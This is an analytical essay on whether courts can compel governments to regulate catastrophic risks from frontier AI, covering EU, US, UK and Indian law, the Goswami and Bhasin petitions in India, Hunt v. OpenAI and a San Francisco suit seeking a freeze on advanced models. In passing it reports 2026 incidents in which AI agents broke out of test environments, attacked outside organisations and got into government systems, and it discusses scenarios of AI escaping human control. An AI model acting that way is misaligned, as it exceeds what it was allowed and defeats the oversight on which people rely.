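# Can courts order governments to adopt preventive AI regulation?

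## What a court is asked to do when it is asked for regulation

Courts usually deal with regulation that already exists. For example, a company challenges a rule, and a judge decides whether the regulator had the power to make it. Less often, a claimant argues that a rule is missing and asks the court to order the government to make one. Claimants have brought such cases over greenhouse gases and nuclear power, and some have begun to bring them over artificial intelligence (AI).

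Claimants want preventive regulation, meaning binding rules that a state adopts before a harm occurs to make it less likely or less severe. The request is hardest to grant when it concerns catastrophic harms from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or a system might escape human control. Nobody can state the probability of such an event with confidence. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ordered any government to regulate against one.

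The usual procedure is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body's act or omission is lawful. Here the complaint is about an omission, the government's failure to regulate AI. A judge can intervene only if the government had a legal duty to act, however unwise its inaction may be. The claimant therefore has to find that duty in a statute, a constitution or a human rights treaty. In constitutions and treaties, this is usually a duty to protect, which requires the state to keep people safe from harm by private parties or other sources.

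### Four requests

The claimant also has to decide who should act.

The most modest request is that an agency use a power the legislature has already given it. The judge can then compare the agency's inaction with the text of the statute. For AI, the obvious candidate is the European Commission, which can now test models and restrict access to them. A claimant might argue that it should have used these powers on a particular model.

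A claimant can ask a court to order the executive to adopt a policy, such as a national plan for keeping advanced AI under human control. Often no statute requires such a plan, and the claimant must then rely on a constitution or a treaty, which gives the court much less text to apply. Petitioners in India have asked courts to direct their government to act on AI.

Asking a court to order the legislature to pass a law is a bigger step. A British court cannot order Parliament to legislate. At most, it can declare an existing Act incompatible with human rights, and the Act stays in force. Some constitutional courts elsewhere have wider powers.

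A claimant can also sue a private developer instead of the state and ask the court for an injunction against training or releasing a model. The judge then does the regulator's work, one defendant at a time. The order binds that developer but not its competitors, so it is poorly suited to a harm that any of several developers could cause.

### Where binding rules on frontier AI exist

Which of these requests makes sense in a given place depends on the law already in force there.

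The European Union has the most AI regulation. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, put in place a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

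The reach of these powers is already in dispute. In the autumn the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked outside organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during tests, but does once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. This distinction is awkward for catastrophic harm because, on the official's reading, the Act would apply only after the escape it needed to prevent.

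In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a company to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

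Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December doubted it would do so within a year. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. As introduced in July, the bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but in November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let more protective state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

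Some American lawsuits over AI rules seek to block regulation rather than compel it. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state rewrote the law before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

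The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The country's AI Security Institute is highly regarded for its model testing, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. It also wants a separate regulator with power to pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

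A narrower measure may arrive sooner through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in late November and contains a clause on AI. Two opinion pieces disagree about the clause's reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the government's October amendment as a broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an agent has caused an incident. A separate private member's bill would prohibit superintelligent AI, but it lacks government backing, and Mondaq described it in September as unlikely to progress far.

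The most modest of the four requests, an order that an agency use a power it already has, is barely available to a claimant in London because no agency there has a general power over frontier models.

### From a declaration to a specified rule

Suppose the claimant wins. The orders open to a court differ in how much they leave for the government to decide.

A declaration is the weakest remedy, because the court states what the law is without ordering anyone to act. For example, a British judge could declare that ministers had breached their duty to protect life by never assessing whether AI systems might escape human control. Ministers normally act on a declaration, but ignoring one is not contempt of court.

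A court can also set aside a refusal to regulate and require new reasons. Suppose campaigners ask a US agency to make developers report dangerous incidents, and the agency refuses because the science is unsettled. If the statute does not allow that reason, the court sets the refusal aside and the agency must reconsider. The agency may refuse again if it gives reasons the statute allows.

When an agency has stayed silent, a deadline to decide is the more natural remedy. If the EU's AI Office had left a complaint about a model unanswered for two years, a court might order it to answer within three months, but the office could still reject the complaint.

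An order as to result removes that option. It fixes an outcome or a deadline and leaves the choice of measures to the government. A court might order that from 2029 no company may release a frontier model in the country without an independent safety test, and the government would decide whether to achieve this through licensing, a new statute or some other route. In a climate case the outcome can be a quantity of emissions, but AI has no agreed unit of that sort. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in British safeguards, and a judge who wanted to fix an acceptable level of risk would face the same gap.

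In the strongest type of order, the court writes the regulation itself and requires the government to adopt it. For example, a court could order the government to prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence.

Who a court order is addressed to matters as much as its wording, since a three-month deadline that is ordinary for an agency would be extraordinary for a parliament.

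### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). With risk, the outcome is unknown but the odds are known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a count of past cases. In one of his examples, some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but the share that bursts is known and nearly constant, so the producer can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. With uncertainty there is no such count, because the situation is too unlike earlier ones. People may still put a number on the odds, but they have to rely on judgement.

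The RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model that links causes to outcomes, the probabilities to put into it, and the value of the outcomes. A judge therefore faces deep uncertainty when credible experts disagree about any of these, even if each side is sure of its view.

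A catastrophe from AI qualifies on all three counts. On the model of how it would come about, many accounts of lost control involve AI systems that build better AI systems without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026 that companies already use AI to help build their next models. Whether systems could eventually do this alone remained highly uncertain, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. Some of these systems do not exist yet. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes a legislative analysis of a Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, that targeted models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

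Druzin and colleagues find no scientific consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe, beyond general agreement that it is not zero. They add that most experts who give warnings claim only that nobody can rule catastrophe out, not that it is likely. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of natural language processing researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a post that Mondaq quotes, Evan Hubinger, who works on the safety of Anthropic's models, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate may turn out to be a good one, but in Knight's terms it is a judgement, because there are no earlier cases from which to calculate the probability.

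The parties also disagree on values. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and there is no formula for how much of that a country should give up to reduce the chance of extinction. Heads of government also disagree. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants international guardrails, while President Trump dismisses the need for them, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

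Much of climate science is more certain. The mechanism by which carbon dioxide warms the planet is settled physics, instruments record the warming, and scientists attach likelihoods to ranges. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C in the long run. A court can take such a range as a finding of fact. Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert* presents climate change as an archetypal case of deep uncertainty, which is true of how economies and governments will behave over a century, but less so of the warming that a given amount of gas causes. A judge in a climate case can therefore start from settled science. In an AI case the nearest thing is the record of incidents in 2026, when agents broke out of test environments and got into government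 systems. A court could find those incidents as facts, and they show that controls fail, but they don't provide a probability of catastrophe.

### Precaution as permission and as duty

Claimants who cannot prove how probable a harm is tend to invoke the precautionary principle. Its best-known text is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, if serious or irreversible damage threatens, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. According to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, this was the first global codification of the precautionary approach.

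Governments carefully limited Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It concerns the environment, it covers only cost-effective measures, and states are to apply it according to their capabilities. The declaration is also not a treaty. Most importantly, Principle 15 rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay, but it doesn't name any measure that a state has to take.

The precautionary principle has a permissive and a mandatory version. Under the permissive version, a state may act before a risk is proven. If the European Commission kept a model off the market and the developer sued, the Commission could reply that it did not have to wait for certainty. Under the mandatory version, a state must act, and the Commission would break the law by failing to keep the model off the market. A claimant who wants new regulation needs the mandatory version, which Druzin and colleagues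 defend for AI. They argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law that covers any existential risk, and that together with the right to life it obliges states to regulate. They also acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. It is an open question whether precaution can compel a government to act or can only justify action it has taken.

### Standing, justiciability and the separation of powers

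A claimant first needs standing, the entitlement to sue. A US federal court requires a concrete and personal injury, present or imminent, which the defendant caused. The order sought must also be within the court's power and likely to remedy the injury, a requirement called redressability. English courts require a "sufficient interest" and fairly readily accept that campaign groups have one. Indian courts are more generous still. EU law is strict. A private person can sue the Commission for inaction only if, broadly, the missing decision would have concerned that person directly and individually. A claim about a global catastrophe is hard to bring under the strict tests, because the catastrophe has not happened and would affect everyone alike, so no claimant's injury is more personal than anyone else's. Redressability is also hard to show. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee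 points out, firms in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, outside British jurisdiction, and an order against the British government would not stop them.

A claimant with standing may still raise a question that a court cannot decide. An issue is justiciable if it is suitable for a court to decide under legal standards. A court can decide whether an agency considered the factors listed in its statute, but it cannot decide what chance of human extinction is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research unless a statute or a constitution supplies a standard. For extreme cases, American courts have the political question doctrine, under which they will not decide an issue that the constitution commits to another branch or that no legal standard governs. Much of the skill in these lawsuits lies in framing a dispute about how much danger is acceptable as a dispute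 about what a statute requires.

The standard objection to court-ordered regulation rests on the separation of powers, under which the legislature makes law, the executive carries it out and the courts decide disputes under it. According to this objection, a court that orders regulation takes a decision that belongs to the legislature or the executive. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It was referring to the companies that now judge the safety of their own models, but its reasoning also applies to judges, whom voters cannot remove either. The strength of the objection depends on the order. It hardly applies when a court tells an agency to answer a complaint by a certain date, because the legislature gave the agency that job, but it would apply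 fully to an order that Parliament enact a licensing scheme for AI training.

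## AI claims filed so far: petitions in India and suits against developers

An advocate asked India's Supreme Court twice in 2026 to make the government act on AI, and both times the judges referred the advocate back to the government. In the United States, claimants have mostly sued the companies that build the models rather than the government. None of the claimants appears to have obtained the order they wanted.

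### The Goswami petition

Narendra Kumar Goswami filed public interest litigation, a procedure that lets almost anyone petition an Indian court on behalf of the public. He asked the court to order the central government to set up an expert committee to frame binding guidelines on AI ethics. According to The New Indian Express' *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026), the guidelines were to cover impact assessments, bias audits, transparency in surveillance and content moderation, data protection, and human oversight of high-risk government systems. Goswami also wanted a complete inventory of the AI systems that public bodies use to allocate welfare, predict crime, recognise faces and moderate content. He wanted the government to audit these systems and publish the results within six weeks. He also asked for steps towards an Act of Parliament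 on the state's development and use of AI.

These requests differ greatly in how far a court would have to intervene. An inventory would only require the government to disclose what it already knows, while binding guidelines would require it to make new policy. The request for legislation goes furthest, although an order to take "steps towards" an Act would require less than an order that Parliament pass one.

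Three judges led by Chief Justice Surya Kant heard the case on 13 August 2026. "Tell us what can we do," they said at the start. Goswami answered that he was pressing one request, for an affidavit from the government disclosing its existing and planned high-risk systems. The judges did not grant it. "We are not the experts," they said, calling the issue highly technical and a matter of policy. They told Goswami to send his petition to the government as a representation, a formal written submission, although he had already sent one in February.

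The judges' reason doesn't fit the request Goswami was pressing. A judge might need expertise in AI to write rules for bias audits, but not to ask ministries for a list of the AI systems they use. The reason fits the rest of the petition better, and the judges may have seen the list as a first step towards it.

The court disposed of the case without any opinion on the merits. Shrivastava (2026), in *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*, reported the outcome as a refusal, while National Herald's *SC asks Centre to examine proposals for regulating high-risk AI systems* led with the instruction that the authorities examine Goswami's suggestions. Both descriptions are fair. The government must examine the suggestions but need not adopt any of them, and neither account mentions a deadline. The judges did not say whether the law requires the government to regulate AI, so Goswami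 got less than a declaration would have given him, but a later claimant can still argue that the duty exists.

### The Bhasin petition

On 30 November 2026 two of the same judges, Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana, refused a petition from another advocate, Puneet Bhasin, about manipulation by social media platforms and AI systems. According to Hindustan Times, Bhasin alleged that platforms collect data on people's behaviour, build profiles from it and select content that exploits psychological weaknesses, often without users' knowledge. Bhasin asked the court to recognise a right to protect one's thoughts and decisions from such manipulation.

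Roy reports in *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation* that Justice Bagchi said, "It is beyond our domain to work out a policy." The judges' written order called the issue "of seminal importance" but complex and in need of legislation, so the central government should consider it "in the first instance". That wording leaves room for another petition if the government does nothing. Bhasin had written to the government on 18 October, only six weeks before the hearing, so it was early to complain that it had not responded.

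Bhasin had also asked the court to declare "mental sovereignty" a fundamental right. The judges replied that *Puttaswamy*, the court's 2017 judgment on privacy, already supplied the legal foundations. They thus accepted that the constitution applies to manipulation by algorithms, but declined to turn it into rules. A claimant may therefore identify a constitutional duty to protect and still not obtain an order.

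### What the same court did in *Vishaka*

India's Supreme Court could have done more at the Goswami hearing on 13 August 2026. In *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), it wrote rules on sexual harassment at work because India had no statute on the subject. Activists and women's groups had petitioned the court after the alleged gang rape of a social worker who had campaigned against child marriage in a Rajasthan village. The judges held that sexual harassment at work violated women's constitutional rights, including equality and life. Among other things, their guidelines required employers to set up complaints committees, each headed by a woman and at least half female. The court made the guidelines "binding and enforceable in law" until Parliament legislated, which it did in 2013.

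For about sixteen years, India regulated workplace harassment through rules that judges had written. This is the strongest type of order a claimant can ask for. The court still has the power to make such an order, so its refusals in 2026 were a choice.

There were reasonable grounds for that choice. In 1997 the Solicitor General, the government's senior lawyer, helped the court during the hearings and gave the government's consent to the text of the guidelines, so the judges were hardly overriding the executive. In 2026 the government already had a different policy. It had published voluntary AI governance guidelines in November 2025 and considered a separate AI law unnecessary for the time being. Binding guidelines from the court would have reversed that policy.

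The judges in *Vishaka* could also draw on the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, which India had ratified. The committee that monitors the convention had already defined sexual harassment and recommended complaints procedures. India has joined no comparable treaty on AI. In 1997, no one seriously disputed that harassment was happening or what a complaints committee was for, either.

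Technical difficulty is a weaker explanation. The Supreme Court's judges were no more expert in spyware than they are in AI, but they still acted on reports that Pegasus spyware had been used against Indian journalists and politicians. In October 2021, they appointed a committee of technical experts under a retired judge to investigate and recommend changes to surveillance law. The Pegasus petitioners did have an advantage over Goswami, because some of them alleged that their own phones had already been attacked.

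*Vishaka* also shows that governments may be slow to carry out judge-made rules. Fifteen years later, in *Medha Kotwal Lele v. Union of India* (2012), the court found that many states had still not properly implemented the guidelines, and it issued further directions.

Neither AI petition was about extinction or similar risks. Goswami dealt with biased and secretive government systems, and Bhasin with manipulation. The court has therefore not said how it would treat a claim that the government must guard against losing control of AI. The judges' reasons in 2026 would apply at least as strongly to such a claim, because the subject is more technical and the policy choices are larger.

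An Indian claimant would have some law to rely on, though. In *Vellore Citizens' Welfare Forum v. Union of India* (1996), the Supreme Court declared the precautionary principle part of Indian law and ordered the government to set up an authority to deal with pollution from tanneries. But a statute already allowed the government to create such an authority, and the pollution in the rivers could be measured. A claimant worried about future AI systems could point to no such statute and no measurable harm.

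### Claims against governments elsewhere

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued a government for failing to protect people from an AI catastrophe. The best-known claims against governments concern the state's own use of algorithms. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, which combined personal data from many agencies to flag possible welfare fraud, because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

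In both cases the state was interfering with people's rights, and the court could tell it to stop. A claim over frontier AI would ask a court to make the state regulate private companies. An Indian case on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) comes a little closer to this. In November 2024 the Delhi High Court told the central government to name the members of a committee to study deepfakes and asked for a report within about three months. The court left any regulation to the government.

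### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

Before suing OpenAI, Hawaii lawyer Tamlyn Hunt worked for two years with state legislators on bills that would have created an office of AI safety and applied the precautionary principle to AI, as he describes in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The bills died early. In May 2025 he sued in federal court, asking for an order that would keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company had put safety measures in place. He took many of those measures from OpenAI's own statements, including an earlier promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. This was sensible because it gave the judge a standard that OpenAI had once accepted.

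OpenAI disputed Hunt's standing and also invoked the political question doctrine. Its lawyers wrote that Hunt's grievances were policy issues that the court could not resolve without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests", according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Hunt answered in his essay that Congress and the president had done nothing to regulate AI and that he was not comfortable leaving the decision to them.

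The judge never ruled on this defence. On 17 September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) because Hunt lacked standing, and the judge declined in a footnote to address political questions.

A federal claimant who wants an injunction against a future injury has to show that the injury is "certainly impending". The judge found the harms Hunt alleged too speculative. She quoted passages of his complaint saying that professional jobs "could" face disruption and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and italicized the words "could" and "may". She also found that these harms would affect Hunt no differently from other residents of Hawaii, and that his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. She doubted that the order would help, since other companies with comparable systems could keep operating in the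 state.

Hunt had cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge a federal agency's failure to regulate greenhouse gases even though regulation would solve only part of the problem. The judge found that case different because Congress had given claimants a procedural right to bring that type of challenge. No statute gave Hunt a similar right against OpenAI.

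Hunt's complaint included expert warnings of extreme risk, but the ruling dealt mostly with injuries to jobs, tourism, culture and elections. A claimant who relied directly on the risk of extinction would avoid the criticism that the harm is too vague to count as an injury, but would still have to meet the rest of the standing test. An earlier complaint about AI's risks to humanity also failed. In *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed the complaint and reminded the claimants that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

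In the Hawaii case, Hunt also invoked the public trust doctrine, which rests on a clause of Hawaii's constitution that requires the state to conserve its natural resources. The judge dismissed this claim for good because the duty falls on the state and its agencies, and Hunt had sued only a private company. He might have done better with this claim by suing the State of Hawaii in its own courts. Hunt described those courts as willing to grant standing to people with technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue. He would still have had to persuade them that a clause about land, water, air, minerals and energy covers AI.

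The judge allowed Hunt to amend his other four claims. Hunt then filed a new complaint and a new request for an injunction, and on 9 October she ordered OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI replied that possible future harms were still not an injury and that an order against one company would not prevent them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). No report of a later ruling has been found.

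### The San Francisco suit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (SpaceX's AI division) in the San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a freeze on increasingly advanced models, according to their joint statement in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*.

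They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite its name, the statute covers more than harm between competitors. Claimants can use it to challenge a practice that breaks another law or offends a policy set by the legislature. Courts can also stop a business that only "proposes" to engage in such a practice, which is useful to anyone worried about a future model.

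*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint lists three public policies the companies allegedly violated: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, keeping businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. The claimants' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, told Common Dreams that the companies create a public nuisance "by knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk".

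Suing in state court avoids some of Hunt's difficulties because California's courts do not have to apply the federal standing test. A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spends resources countering a practice that threatens its existing mission. This explains why the nonprofits say, according to Scripps News, that they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models. The companies may reply that advocacy groups normally spend resources this way, and the court will have to look at what each group spent and why.

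The claimants also have stronger evidence than Hunt, who could offer mostly predictions. They can cite the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the nuisance argument rests on both past incidents and future harm. But the past incidents support a narrower order than the claimants want. If an agent broke into a company's servers during a test, a judge could order its developer to isolate its tests properly. To justify a freeze on all more capable models, the claimants have to show that nothing less would prevent the harm, and for that they must rely on predictions.

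Athrappully reports that the order would ban each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its own most capable current model. It would not affect existing products, as Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* points out. A judge would need to determine whether a new model is more capable, which is difficult when a model can be better at mathematics and worse at writing. The ban would also set a different limit for each company. If Meta's best model were weaker than OpenAI's, Meta could not build a model as capable as the one OpenAI could still sell.

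It is also unclear when the freeze would end. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants it to last until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future". A court would struggle to determine whether the public has had a say, though it can establish that a company has installed a safeguard.

California's AI legislation may help both sides. The claimants can cite the state's frontier AI statute as evidence that state policy favours safe development. The companies can answer that the legislature considered the risks and chose to require published safety frameworks and incident reports rather than impose a ban. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to override the legislature where it has permitted conduct or decided that the conduct should not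 give rise to a claim. The court also warned that conduct is not permitted merely because the legislature has not prohibited it, so it is debatable whether a statute that requires disclosure permits everything it does not forbid.

California judges can also abstain from a case under this law if deciding it would require them to take over an agency's functions or settle complex economic policy. A freeze on five of the world's largest AI developers is an obvious candidate for abstention. The claimants' best reply is that there is no agency to defer to. They make a similar point in their complaint, arguing that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

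The case is at an early stage, and no court appears to have ruled on it by early December 2026. Meta declined to comment when the claimants filed it, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

State governments have begun to ask for similar orders. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that they launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker. In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, Hindustan Times reports. Eight other states sued the company in October, seeking financial penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Attorneys general can usually sue to enforce consumer protection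 law without showing that they were personally injured, so Hunt's main obstacle matters less to them. But "aligned with human values" would be a very hard standard for a judge to apply.

### An injunction compared with an order to regulate

A claimant who sues a developer has to show that the company is breaking the law or is about to, but not that the state has a duty to act. The separation-of-powers objection also seems weaker because the judge doesn't give orders to ministers or legislators, but it still applies when the judge has to decide how much danger is acceptable. By ordering a freeze, the judge makes that decision for the public as well as for the company.

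The two types of order also differ in whom they bind and how they are enforced. If a court orders a government to regulate, officials draft rules, consult the industry and send inspectors, and the rules also bind companies founded later. An injunction against developers applies to the defendants it names. OpenAI raised this objection to Florida's suit, saying that AI policies should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". The San Francisco claimants have partly addressed it by suing five developers, but an order against those five would still leave out Chinese developers and any new entrant. The judge would also have no inspectors and would learn of violations mainly from the parties.

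In California, a private claimant who obtains a temporary injunction before trial normally also has to give security for the losses the injunction causes the defendant, in case the claim later fails. The judge sets the amount. A few months' delay could cost a large AI developer billions of dollars, and a nonprofit might be unable to afford the security even after persuading the judge to grant the injunction. A claimant who asks a court to make a government regulate does not usually have to cover the industry's lost profits.

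An injunction can impose a slowdown that AI developers may not be free to agree on themselves. On 18 September 2026, four AI users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in San Francisco for allegedly agreeing to slow down. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the claimants argue that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slower pace in an essay, his competitors publicly endorsed it the same day, and this amounted to an illegal agreement to restrict output. They say the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, as Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The case was continuing in mid-November, when the judge refused to let SpaceX's division separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims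 In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

The law firm Vinson & Elkins, which Legal 500 cites, thinks that joint safety tests are lawful but that an agreement between rivals to hold back innovation is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. Neither a regulation nor a freeze that a judge imposed after a contested case would be such an agreement.

### *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*

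The US Supreme Court has considered a case in which claimants asked judges to limit an industry before a regulator had done so. In 2004 eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued four private power companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. The claimants said these were the country's five largest emitters of carbon dioxide and produced about a tenth of all US emissions of the gas from human activity. They argued that the emissions were a public nuisance under federal common law, which federal judges develop in a few areas where Congress has not legislated. They asked the court to cap each company's emissions and then reduce them by a set percentage every year for at least a decade.

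In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Court unanimously rejected this claim. The Clean Air Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants, and this displaced any judge-made limits, even though the EPA had not yet set its own. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that even if the agency decided to set none, federal judges could only review that decision under the statute and could not use the common law of nuisance to reach a different result.

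Ginsburg also gave practical reasons. An acceptable level of emissions depends on a balance between environmental benefit, the country's need for energy and the risk of economic disruption. Before setting that level, an agency can commission studies, consult experts and invite comments from anyone interested. A trial judge is confined to the evidence in the case and would issue what she called "ad hoc, case-by-case injunctions". The Indian judges meant something close to this when they said that they were not the experts, but Ginsburg could point to an expert agency that already had the job of regulating emissions.

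The Court did not accept the power companies' argument that judges should stay out of the matter. One justice took no part, and the other eight divided equally on standing and the other threshold objections, including the political question doctrine. The tie left in place the lower court's decision to hear the case but set no precedent. The justices did not decide whether the claimants could sue under state nuisance law.

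Congress has not told any federal agency to limit frontier AI, so no statute has displaced federal common law in that area as the Clean Air Act did for power plants. Claimants would still have to establish standing and then persuade a federal court to extend nuisance law to AI, because federal judges have recognised nuisance claims mainly over pollution that crosses state borders.

The San Francisco claimants rely on state law, which *American Electric Power* does not displace. A federal statute could still override their claim, and the parties would then argue over what Congress intended. For example, it is debatable whether the original FRONTIER Act's bar on new state obligations would have covered an injunction under an old unfair competition statute.

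If Congress gave an agency power to limit frontier models, federal nuisance claims would probably end at once, even if the agency never used that power. Claimants could instead petition the agency for a rule and challenge a refusal in court.

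## Massachusetts v. EPA: making an agency use a power it already has

On 20 October 1999, nineteen private organisations petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. They included Greenpeace, two solar industry associations and Public Citizen, which is now one of the nonprofits seeking a freeze on AI models in San Francisco. Their petition led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), probably the closest that court has come to making an unwilling agency regulate a global harm.

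### The petition and the refusal

The petitioners relied on section 202 of the Clean Air Act, under which the head of the EPA "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that "in his judgment" contributes to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The agency has some freedom in forming that judgment, but once it concludes that the pollution endangers people, it must regulate.

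Congress added the words "may reasonably be anticipated" to the Act in 1977. The previous version covered only pollution that "endangers" health, and Congress changed it to endorse a court ruling that the EPA should act to prevent harm even when the harm is uncertain. The petitioners could therefore rely on a precautionary standard in a statute, which an American court can enforce far more readily than a principle from an international declaration.

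The EPA took almost four years to answer the petition. Its general counsel had concluded in 1998 that it had the power to regulate carbon dioxide. In 2001 the agency invited comments on the petition and received more than 50,000. That year the National Research Council, reporting at the White House's request, found that greenhouse gases were accumulating because of human activity and that temperatures were rising.

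On 8 September 2003 the EPA refused the petition. It now said the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over climate change, and that it would not use such authority even if it had any, because the National Research Council had written that the link between emissions and warming could not be "unequivocally established". The EPA also called rules for cars a piecemeal approach. It preferred the president's programme of research and voluntary cuts, and feared regulating alone would weaken him in negotiations with developing countries.

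Twelve states, led by Massachusetts, and several local governments joined the organisations in court. They lost in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges to the EPA's national rules under the Clean Air Act. On 2 April 2007, the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four.

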